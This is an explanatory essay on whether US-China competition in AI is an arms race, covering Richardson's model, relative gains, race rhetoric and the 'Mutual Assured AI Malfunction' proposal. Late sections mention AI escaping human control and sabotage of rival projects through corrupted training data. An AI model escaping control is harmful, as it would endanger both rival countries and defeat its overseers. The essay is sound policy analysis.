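Recruitment data would help identify objectors who never apply. Google signed its agreement in April 2026, a few months after Anthropic refused similar terms. If candidates' values matter much, the share who turn down Google for Anthropic should have risen that spring, particularly among those with no interest in defence. Both companies could check this in their hiring records, though they would have to account for changes in pay and in the relative quality of their models.

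## How does spending on AI feed rivalry between states?

When one state spends more on AI, its rivals may feel less safe and spend more themselves. American officials and companies often cite China as a reason to spend more on AI, but there is little evidence that the Chinese government sets its AI spending in response. Spending on military AI has been too small a part of defence budgets to count as an arms race by the usual definition, although the Pentagon's 2027 request would come closer. This rivalry is harder to judge than earlier ones over ships or missiles, because most AI spending is civilian and each side has to guess how much of it would be useful in a war.

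### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. A country might buy AI-guided drones only to repel an invasion. Its neighbour can see the drones but not the intention, and the same drones could be used to attack. If the neighbour buys drones too, the first country will take this as proof that it was right to worry, and both will have spent more without becoming safer.

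Making a rival less secure can be worthwhile, since it may deter an attack. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser to argue that the harm comes from the rival's response. A state sometimes gains from arming even if its rival arms too, but at other times it would do better to hold back or negotiate limits. Glaser calls a build-up poorly matched to the dangers a state faces "suboptimal arming". Haydn Belfield and a co-author warn of this mistake in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, and point out that fears of falling behind in the nuclear competition were sometimes exaggerated.

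AI makes it easier for governments to misjudge their relative military strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

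Some analysts fear that a country could use advanced AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would threaten the enemy's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a very capable AI. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear, even if unfounded, could make a government quick to strike in a crisis.

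The speed of machine decisions also creates a dilemma for states. A US deputy defence secretary once asked how the Pentagon should respond if its rivals let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre compares the problem to automated share trading, which has contributed to sudden "flash crashes". States at war have no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading when prices move too fast.

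### Richardson's arms-race equation

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out the standard mathematical model of an arms race in the 1930s. It has one equation for each state:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two states' military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast each is changing.
- k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's spending.
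- a and b measure how much the burden of its own spending holds each state back.
- g and h are grievances, which push spending up whatever the rival does. Negative values stand for goodwill.

In the model, spending settles at a steady level if the burdens outweigh the reactions, meaning that ab is greater than kl. If kl is greater than ab, each increase provokes a larger one and spending escalates without limit.

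The table shows two invented cases, calculated one year at a time. Both states start with budgets of 10 billion, a burden of 1 and a grievance of 10 billion, so each state's budget the next year is its reaction multiplied by its rival's current budget, plus 10 billion.

| Year | Each state's spending if the reaction is 0.5 | Each state's spending if the reaction is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
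| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 46.4 |
| Long run | 20 | No limit |

Even in the stable case, mutual suspicion leads each state to spend 20 billion, twice what it would spend if neither reacted to the other. Strong reactions can also drive spending down. If the two states start from low spending and feel goodwill instead of grievance, each cut encourages another.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that states react mechanically, without thinking ahead, and that legislatures never refuse to pay. It also cannot currently be fitted to military AI spending, because China publishes no yearly figures. The equation is still useful for AI because it separates three influences on a budget that people often confuse: the rival's spending, the burden at home, and older grievances.

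### How much civilian AI should a rival count?

Richardson's states know what their rivals spend on arms. With a dual-use technology, they also have to decide how much of the rival's civilian spending to treat as military:

perceived threat = military spending + (share counted × civilian spending)

Suppose a country spends 10 billion on military AI and 300 billion on civilian AI. A rival that ignores the civilian spending sees a threat of 10 billion. If the rival thinks a tenth of the civilian spending has military value, it adds 30 billion and sees a threat of 40 billion. At a twentieth, the threat would be 25 billion, and at a fifth it would be 70 billion. Counting a tenth instead of a twentieth adds 15 billion, which is more than the country's entire military AI budget.

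In the stable case above, suppose that each state also has 300 billion of civilian AI spending and that its rival counts a tenth of it. Each state's military spending then settles at 50 billion instead of 20 billion. The civilian money works like an additional grievance, in that it raises the level at which military spending settles but does not turn a stable rivalry into a runaway one. The rivalry could become a runaway one if civilian spending also grew in response to the rival, for example because a government subsidised data centres to stay ahead.

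A rival would be unreasonable to ignore a state's civilian spending on AI. Scharre expects AI's civilian uses to matter more than its military ones in the long run, much as the civilian uses of industry did. In 1790, Europe had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900, Europe had 62 percent and China 6 percent, and most of the factories behind that shift did not make weapons. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land.

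However, the share of commercial spending that should count as military is unknown, and small differences in that share now amount to billions of dollars. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, compared with about $360 billion in 2025. A Chinese planner who counted a tenth of this spending as military would see the American military effort grow by about $29 billion in a year without any decision by the Pentagon.

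Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones, but China's policy of military-civil fusion gives an American planner more reason to count a large share of that spending as military. A third of China's estimated $68 billion of AI investment in 2025 would be about $23 billion, or 14 times the usual estimate of what the Chinese military spends on AI. Planners in each country could therefore see the other as far more threatening than its military budget suggests. Neither side could easily check its guess, because the same computers can serve customers and run military simulations.

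### Is there an AI arms race?

Scholars disagree about whether to call this rivalry an arms race. Scharre argued in 2021 that it was not one, using a definition that Michael Wallace published in 1979. In Wallace's definition, an arms race has these features:

1. Two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The historical average is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent.
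2. The cause is military competition between them, not domestic politics.
3. The states have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

Scharre accepted that the US and China arguably met the last condition, but he thought AI clearly did not meet the one on spending. According to the best estimate, from Bloomberg Government, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That was too little to make total military spending grow abnormally fast.

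Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, makes the more basic objection that the phrase "arms race" "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". AI is more like electricity, which armies use but which mostly serves other purposes, than like missiles or other weapons that states stockpile. If Roff is right, even very high spending on AI would not amount to an arms race, because most of the money would not go to weapons.

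Scharre had not changed his view by December 2025. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that AI made up about 1 percent of American defence spending and was "not even a priority". He described the rivalry as a contest to adopt AI. He estimated that the US military is at least five years behind the best available AI, so it matters little whether American laboratories are six or twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

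The Pentagon's later budget requests are a harder test. The table compares them with Scharre's original figure, but the amounts cover different things. The 2020 amount is for research, the 2026 amount is for autonomous machines, and the 2027 amount is for drones, computing and command systems.

| Budget | AI and autonomy | Share of the Pentagon's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, estimate | $5 billion | 0.7% |
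| 2026, request | $13.4 billion | 1.4% |
| 2027, full request | $113 billion | 7.8% |
| 2027, request without reconciliation money | At most $13.5 billion | 1.2% |

The full 2027 request would have made AI a priority, even by a strict count. Besides the money for computing and drone software, the Department of War asked for $2.4 billion for secret "AI-enabled deterrence" projects and $500 million to speed up the use of AI across the department. Together these four items make up 3.7 percent of the total, about five times the share in 2020.

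Wallace defines an arms race by the growth of military spending as a whole, so a large share alone does not meet the definition. The request looks like an arms race by this measure, since it would raise the Pentagon's budget by 44 percent in a year, but AI and drones would account for at most a quarter of the increase. It also included $113 billion for the defence industry and its supplies, $47 billion for munitions, and $36 billion mainly for barracks and other buildings.

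Congress has not approved the reconciliation money, and without it the increase is about 9 percent before adjusting for inflation. It would be about 16 percent if the $69 billion that senators want to move into the regular budget were added. China's official defence budget grew by about 7 percent in yuan in 2026, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below the threshold that the definition requires both sides to exceed.

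Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, but less securely than in 2021, when the Pentagon was requesting little money for AI. It now requests a great deal, and the conclusion depends partly on Congress continuing to refuse those requests.

The definition may also fit AI poorly. Scharre points out that adding private investment would make the total much larger but would weaken the case for calling the competition an "arms" race, because most of the money does not buy weapons. Even so, a rival that counts a tenth of civilian spending toward the total may react as though it were in an arms race.

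### An innovation race

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The Dangerous Image of the 'AI Arms Race'"), propose a different name, the "geopolitical innovation race". They summarise a study, written with Daniel Lambach, of 34 strategy papers from China, the US and the EU. It compared the papers with what one would expect in an arms race:

| Feature | In an arms race | In the strategy papers |
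|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Governments move between this view and hopes of shared gains |
| Who competes | Unified states | Networks of ministries, companies and universities |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic growth and status |
| What AI is | A weapon | Mostly a key technology for the economy and society |

In their papers, the US stresses leadership and free markets, the EU stresses regulation, and China describes ministries, provinces and leading companies working together. The papers discuss AI weapons, such as the "killer bees" in a Chinese document, less often than AI as a general technology. *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (PEASEC, Technical University of Darmstadt, 2025) adds that countries have chances to cooperate but rarely use them.

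This describes what governments said they wanted better than "arms race" does. It is weaker evidence of what they do, since public strategies are unlikely to disclose secret weapons programmes. Many of the papers also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the large drone orders. Schmid and colleagues themselves note that the American state and its technology companies have grown closer since 2025, which makes the US look less like the free market described in its own strategy papers.

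Other scholars doubt that there is a single race. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a collection of short papers in the journal Geopolitics, describes several overlapping competitions in which AI strengthens older forms of military power, such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. This fits with how armed forces usually buy AI as part of something else. It also suggests that two states could compete hard in drones but barely in military logistics.

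### The dangers of calling it a race

Describing AI development as a race matters if it changes behaviour. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict might become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

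Some American officials now defend taking more risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes this as an example of how the idea of a race weakens caution.

Evidence that a race leads to accidents is mostly indirect. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that hurried armed forces skip tests, but not that foreign competition hurries them.

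Arbel and Tokson make the stronger claim that the idea of a race "manufactures" the security dilemma. Each side reads the other's investment as a sign of aggression and invests more, which seems to confirm that the race was real. They also doubt that racing makes states much safer, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model four months later.

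Arbel and Tokson's argument is less convincing for hardware. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades. The US still has far more computing power than China. Spending on chips and data centres may therefore buy a longer lead than spending on new methods, and a rival would have more reason to fear it.

### Do governments spend more because of each other?

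American officials often cite China when discussing AI. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a programme to develop AI that matches people at most mental tasks, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the US is in a race for "global dominance".

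The Pentagon's AI research request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or roughly 31 percent a year. That is consistent with a response to China, but spending on any new technology can grow quickly from a small base, and the commission's fivefold rise did not happen in those years.

The 2027 request is less explicit about the rival. In its section on AI and autonomy, the Department of War bases the drone programme on "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and wants faster AI projects to "stay ahead of our adversaries", but it does not name China. It justifies the $46 billion of computing mainly as a way to reduce waste. China could still be the main reason, since officials may see no need to name it and some details are secret. But those pages alone do not establish that the Pentagon was responding to Chinese spending.

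There is even less evidence about China's reasons. Two Chinese statements often appear in the American debate. A 2017 government plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts. These statements set a goal of leadership, but they do not show that Chinese spending rises when American spending does.

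Recent Chinese plans look even less like a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a state programme to build such AI would need. Rendall and colleagues similarly conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

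In Richardson's terms, China seems to react weakly to American AI spending, but it may instead want to react and find the burden too high. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If China is not interested, more American spending may provoke little response, but if it is only short of chips, it could respond strongly once it had them.

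China may also be responding to the US in ways its public plans do not reveal. Its military AI purchases are partly secret, and forecasts that total AI investment in the country would double in 2026 are equally consistent with a response to the US and with ordinary commercial growth.

American rhetoric about an AI race may affect the debate over safety rules in China. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, told Transformer that at a 2025 conference she attended in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for such rules. This is the clearest sign that the rhetoric affects China, but one remark cannot show an effect on spending.

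### Companies that cite the race

American companies have cited competition with China when asking for money since at least 2017. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started a huge project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch".

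Companies that sell to the military have made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the US on AI. The CSET estimate of Chinese military AI spending comes close to supporting this claim when spending is measured as a share of the defence budget, but not when it is measured in dollars. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, which also pressed for a larger AI budget, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

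These contracts don't show that the argument worked. The $10 billion is a potential value, and both companies sold products that the Pentagon might have wanted anyway. The Pentagon's overall spending is better evidence. After companies and officials had spent eight years warning of a race, Scharre still put AI at about 1 percent of the defence budget at the end of 2025.

Companies also use the race as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind China. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the government on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for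 training data.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values and that several senators then repeated the link. This sequence is weak evidence that the witnesses influenced the senators, who may already have agreed. A House Republican quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* said without prompting that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence".

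Appeals to competition with China do not always persuade lawmakers. In 2025 lobbyists told Congress that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was important for beating China, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

People who believe countries are in an AI race still disagree about policy. At an event reported in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but wanted other countries to build on American technology. Nvidia has gone further and called the controls misguided. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI models, while AMD and Nvidia want to sell chips in China.

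A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. Amodei may be right about chips, and some executives sincerely fear a world in which China leads in AI. The researchers He and Heeks reviewed writing on an "AI cold war" and found that officials and policy experts had their own reasons for comparing the AI rivalry to the Cold War, mainly that AI's military uses made it seem vital to national security. Critics in the same literature say the comparison exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors. Both accounts could be true, since companies may be repeating a fear that officials already had.

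By 2026 the argument had spread to disputes with no obvious link to defence. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes how supporters of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scholars. According to one theory, Chinese propaganda was partly to blame for Americans' opposition to data centres.

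### Ukraine and commercial competition

The war in Ukraine explains much of the recent drone spending at least as well as rivalry with China does. Bego calls Russia's 2022 invasion a major cause of the renewed interest in military and dual-use technology, because it raised defence budgets and showed that cheap commercial products could work in battle. Private investment in defence exceeded $48 billion in 2025, including large sums for companies that make AI and autonomous drones. European governments would have reason to buy such weapons even if China and the US were on good terms.

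For the US, the two explanations overlap. American planners worry about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and Scharre notes that Xi has told his armed forces to be ready for one by 2027. The Pentagon may have learned from the war in Ukraine which weapons to buy while expecting to need them against China. Some purchases have simpler causes. For example, part of the money for missile interceptors in the 2027 request would replace those US forces had fired in the previous year.

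Commercial competition is the most likely explanation for most private AI spending. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that companies invest for profit and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. China's Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. This annual amount is less than 3 percent of what the four big American companies plan to spend in 2026, so each of them faces a much greater competitive threat from the other three than from Alibaba.

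CEPA also notes that the leading companies "are not building weapons". That is still broadly true, but it reassures rival states less than it used to, because several of these companies now supply models to the Pentagon's classified networks.

Rivalry between states seems to have the most effect on regulation and on how much funding governments request, and the least on what companies spend. Talk of an AI race has given American politicians a reason not to regulate AI companies and the Pentagon a reason to request more money. So far it has not persuaded Congress to fund most of the 2027 request, and companies would probably have built most of their data centres anyway.

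### When AI companies move closer to armed forces

Closer ties between companies and armed forces could make commercial spending look more threatening. In a Chatham House paper, Bego describes the trend of "patriotic tech", in which commercial AI companies seek defence contracts and present themselves as supporting their government's aims. Bego expects this to help armed forces but also to increase distrust between countries and encourage them to stop depending on one another's technology.

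Rivalry could grow even if nobody spent more on AI, because one government might start to see more of another country's existing commercial spending as military. When Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, a foreign government might reasonably have counted little of the company's spending as military. If Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon led the same government to count a tenth of Alphabet's $91 billion of capital spending in 2025 instead of a hundredth, its estimate of military spending would rise by about $8 billion. That increase would be about 40 times the maximum value of the Pentagon's contract with Google, which is $200 million.

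A company's refusal to cooperate with its government may no longer reassure other governments much. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a foreign official could conclude that American companies will come under heavy pressure to cooperate in a crisis. Americans have long had a similar concern about Chinese companies.

Bego's evidence for growing distrust is mainly that governments are trying to depend less on foreign AI. Many now want "sovereign AI", meaning models and data centres under their own control, even if these cost more or work less well. They may fear foreign armed forces, but they may also want local jobs or worry that an American company will raise its prices. But the trend includes allies of the US, so the distrust is not confined to the rivalry with China.

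Military ties could also keep AI spending high after the commercial case for it has weakened. Investors are increasingly asking whether data centres will earn back their cost. Bego thinks governments might support AI companies through a fall in the market because they consider the companies strategically important. He also thinks the biggest spenders are already seeking government contracts and help. If a government rescued them, a rival state would have good reason to count more of the companies' spending as military.

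## Is competition in AI zero-sum?

Competition in AI is only partly zero-sum. In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses. Competition for military advantage is close to zero-sum, as is competition for chips and skilled people while their supply is fixed. Knowledge is different because two countries can use the same idea at once. A serious AI accident could hurt both sides. The main disagreement is over whether a country could turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If it could, its rivals would have reason to fear even its civilian progress.

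### What states compete for

Military advantage is relative. If American forces get better at finding Chinese submarines, those submarines become less safe. The advantage lasts until the other side copies the technology or finds a countermeasure, which can take months for a new AI method and decades for something like a stealth aircraft. Rival armed forces still share some interests. Both would benefit from warning systems that give fewer false alarms, for example, and both would lose from a war that neither wanted.

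Advanced chips are scarce enough that one country's purchases can leave fewer for others. If factories can make 10 million in a year and American companies buy 7 million, only 3 million remain for everyone else. Chipmakers can build more factories given several years, but US export controls would still limit China's supply. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales. Because both countries lose commercially, the controls make sense only if the US gains enough security from a wider gap between it and China in AI.

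When an AI researcher moves from Beijing to San Francisco, the US gains a researcher and China loses one. Training a replacement takes years, so competition for researchers is close to zero-sum in the short run. Over a decade or two, universities can expand to train more of them. Former colleagues in China can also read the researcher's new work, unless the new employer keeps it secret.

Competition for market share is zero-sum, because one country can gain share only if others lose it. But every country's sales can rise if the market grows. If American companies go from 60 percent of a $100 billion market to 50 percent of a $200 billion one, their sales rise from $60 billion to $100 billion, and other countries' sales rise from $40 billion to $100 billion.

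Knowledge is the least zero-sum of the five. A Chinese laboratory that learns a method from an American paper does not stop Americans from using it. Secrecy can give the discoverer a temporary advantage, but DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about four months. Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding in some countries is associated with more private research in others, although companies there may have been trying to keep up with foreign rivals rather than learning from them.

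| What states compete for | Does one side's gain cost the other? | Over what period? |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Mostly | Until the rival copies or counters it |
| Chips | Yes, while supply is fixed | A few years, or longer under export controls |
| Skilled people | Yes, while supply is fixed | At least the length of a PhD |
| Markets | Shares do, total sales need not | Shares always add up to 100 percent |
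| Knowledge | Only through secrecy | Often months for AI methods |

### Relative gains

States sometimes turn down deals that would benefit them. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, explained this through relative gains, meaning how a state's benefits compare with a rival's. No world government protects states from one another, so a state has to worry that a partner that gains more from a deal will later be a stronger enemy. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because, on this view, they care more about not falling behind than about gaining as much as possible.

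A simple formula shows how this can prevent cooperation:

value of an outcome = own gain − w × rival's gain

The weight w measures how much a state minds its rival's gains. If w is 0, the state ignores them. If w is 1 for both states, each cares only about the difference between their gains, and the contest is zero-sum.

Suppose countries A and B could share AI research. If they cooperated, A would gain 6 and B would gain 4, while each would gain 2 alone.

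| | A's gain | B's gain | Value to B | If w = 0.25 | If w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 6 | 4 | 4 − 6w | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| No cooperation | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2w | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Cooperation gives B 2 more than it would have alone, and gives A 4 more. If B values its own payoff minus w times A's, cooperating is worth 4 − 6w to B and refusing is worth 2 − 2w, so B refuses when w is greater than one half. A, weighing B's payoff in the same way, would accept at any w below 2.

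A could save the deal by giving B some of its gain. If A transferred 1, each would get 5, and B would refuse only if w were above 1. This is one reason negotiators spend so much time on how to divide benefits that everyone wants.

Grieco's own formula takes the state's gain and subtracts k times the difference between the partner's gain and the state's. B then values cooperation at 4 − 2k and refusal at 2, so it refuses when k is above 1. The two formulas agree, because k = 1 corresponds to w = 1/2 (in general, w = k/(1 + k)).

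Lieshout (1992) objected in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco neglected what would happen without a deal. A state might hate that an ally gains more from an alliance, but join anyway because the alternative is conquest by a common enemy. An AI disaster could pose a similar threat. If the lack of an agreement left A and B each with a loss of 10 instead of a gain of 2, B would refuse the original deal only if w were above 0.875. Shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible even between states that strongly mind each other's gains.

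*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that relative gains also matter less when there are more states. Suppose B compares itself with the average of its rivals. If A is the only rival, cooperation raises that average by 4. If another rival is outside the deal, the average rises by only 2, and B refuses only if w is above 1. B also has to consider that A might make the deal with another state.

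*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced the concern with relative gains to states' circumstances rather than their preferences. A state may care only about its own welfare and still fear a partner's larger gain, if the partner could use it to attack. When war would be very damaging, that fear is weaker and cooperation is easier. Grieco replied to Powell and Snidal in an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He thought Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions, and that Powell had left out other reasons to worry about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that did not need the disputed assumptions.

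Snidal accepted that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states are central. His result is less reassuring for frontier AI than for most areas of trade, because the US and China together have received more than four-fifths of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Powell's account seems the most useful for AI because it identifies a factor that could change, namely how easily a country could turn an AI lead into a successful attack.

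### Does a larger civilian share help?

Competition in AI might become less zero-sum as more AI serves civilian purposes. China has good reason to mind if the US gets better missiles, but little reason to mind if it gets better cancer drugs. If most of AI's benefits are like the drugs, neither country should mind the other's gains much on average.

The usual reply is that civilian progress brings military power. Armed forces can use general models directly, and a richer country can buy more weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add that AI agents could do the work of skilled employees, so a country's economic power would depend on how many advanced chips it had to run them on. Chips bought for civilian use, such as by an insurance company, would then add to national strength much as extra workers do.

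Both arguments fit into one formula:

w = m + c × (1 − m)

Here m is the military share of AI's benefits. The formula assumes that a rival counts all of the other side's military gains as a loss to itself, but only a fraction c of the civilian gains. The table uses invented values.

| Military share of benefits (m) | w if c = 0.1 | w if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.55 |

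In the example of A and B, the deal fails when w is above one half. If civilian gains cause little alarm, cutting the military share from 60 to 10 percent is enough for B to accept. If civilian gains count for half as much as military gains, B still refuses after the cut. At a military share of 10 percent, B accepts only if c, the weight of civilian gains relative to military gains, is below about 0.44.

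A larger civilian share of funding makes AI less zero-sum, but perhaps not by enough to change what states do. American AI research was mostly military-funded in the 1960s, when AI had few uses. It is now mostly privately funded, yet politicians are far more inclined to describe AI development as a race. AI has become more useful as the civilian share has grown, and states have more reason to worry about rivals having a useful technology.

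The fraction c also depends on policy. It rises as AI companies work more closely with armed forces, and it would fall if rivals could confirm that a data centre served only civilian customers. Shifting funding from a defence ministry to a science agency does little to lower c if the research is still used in the same weapons.

### The case for a decisive lead

A lead is decisive if the country that has it could impose its will on its rivals. The best argument that AI could provide such a lead starts with AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival that started six months behind could then be five years behind, measured at today's pace of progress.

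The leader might use this advantage to develop weapons that no one else could counter. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of superiority. A cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure would give its owner great power, but a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate. A system that located every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stopped every warhead, could prevent even that retaliation. One side could then fight a war with little harm to itself, which by Powell's reasoning would give states strong reason to care about relative gains.

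Supporters of racing can argue that some country will develop advanced AI first and that it should be a democracy. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to overthrow. Even someone who sees AI mainly as a source of better medicine might want their own country to win the race, since losing could be permanent.

Hendrycks and his coauthors, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, nevertheless oppose trying to win that kind of monopoly, even though Schmidt and Wang had both pressed the US government to spend more on AI to compete with China. All three still want the US to build drones and make its own chips. But they think a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would provoke an attack before it succeeded. They expect that China would not wait to find out whether the US would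 use superintelligence kindly or lose control of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching a monopoly on AI could steal its plans, bribe an insider to corrupt the training data, hack the cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Moving the computers underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They conclude that neither side can expect to complete a bid for monopoly without interference.

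The proposal's weak point is that a state would have to recognise a dangerous project, but military and civilian data centres can look the same from outside. A government might miss a threat, or attack a harmless site and start the war it wanted to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site complied with an agreement. They call this idea speculative.

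The risk of losing control of the AI is the other reason not to race for a monopoly. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could accept a risk of more than 10 percent if losing to a rival seemed just as bad. Both countries would lose if the AI escaped control, so even a race for total dominance is not strictly zero-sum.

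### The case against a decisive lead

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers have risen by spreading new technology through their economies rather than by inventing it first. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they change most industries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding concludes from past industrial revolutions that the leading countries trained many people to use these technologies and adopted them widely. Ding told Kevin Wang in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025) that these countries did not necessarily monopolise the latest inventions.

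Suppose a tool makes any firm that adopts it 20 percent more productive. The country that invented it has the tool first, but only a tenth of its economy adopts it, so output rises 2 percent. A rival gets the tool two years later and spreads it through half of its economy, so output there rises 10 percent. The first country would have gained much more from better training in how to use the tool, which could have spread it to more firms, than from two years of exclusive use.

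Some evidence suggests that AI is a general-purpose technology. In China Leadership Monitor, Ding cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to qualify than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. Job advertisements are an early sign, though, and show where employers hope to use AI rather than how much it has raised output.

Ding's argument makes AI look less zero-sum, since a country can train its own engineers without taking anything from a rival. Countries would still compete, because one that adopts AI faster will grow relative to others, and its rivals may resent that. Their best response would be to improve their own schools and companies, which is much safer than racing to build a superweapon.

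Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that this research mainly concerns economic growth and has less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. This limit is important because supporters of a decisive lead are mostly worried about weapons. Scharre partly addresses that worry by pointing out that the US military adopts AI too slowly for a lead of a few months to matter much.

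The disagreement depends on whether AI will keep spreading at the pace of earlier technologies. If AI can design better AI and train people to use it, which steam engines could not do for themselves, history is a poor guide and a short lead might become a long one. If progress still depends on building factories, running experiments and persuading organisations to change, rivals will have time to catch up. Ding's account looks stronger for the economy as a whole. The case for a decisive lead is strongest for cyberweapons, which an intelligence agency could use without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI.

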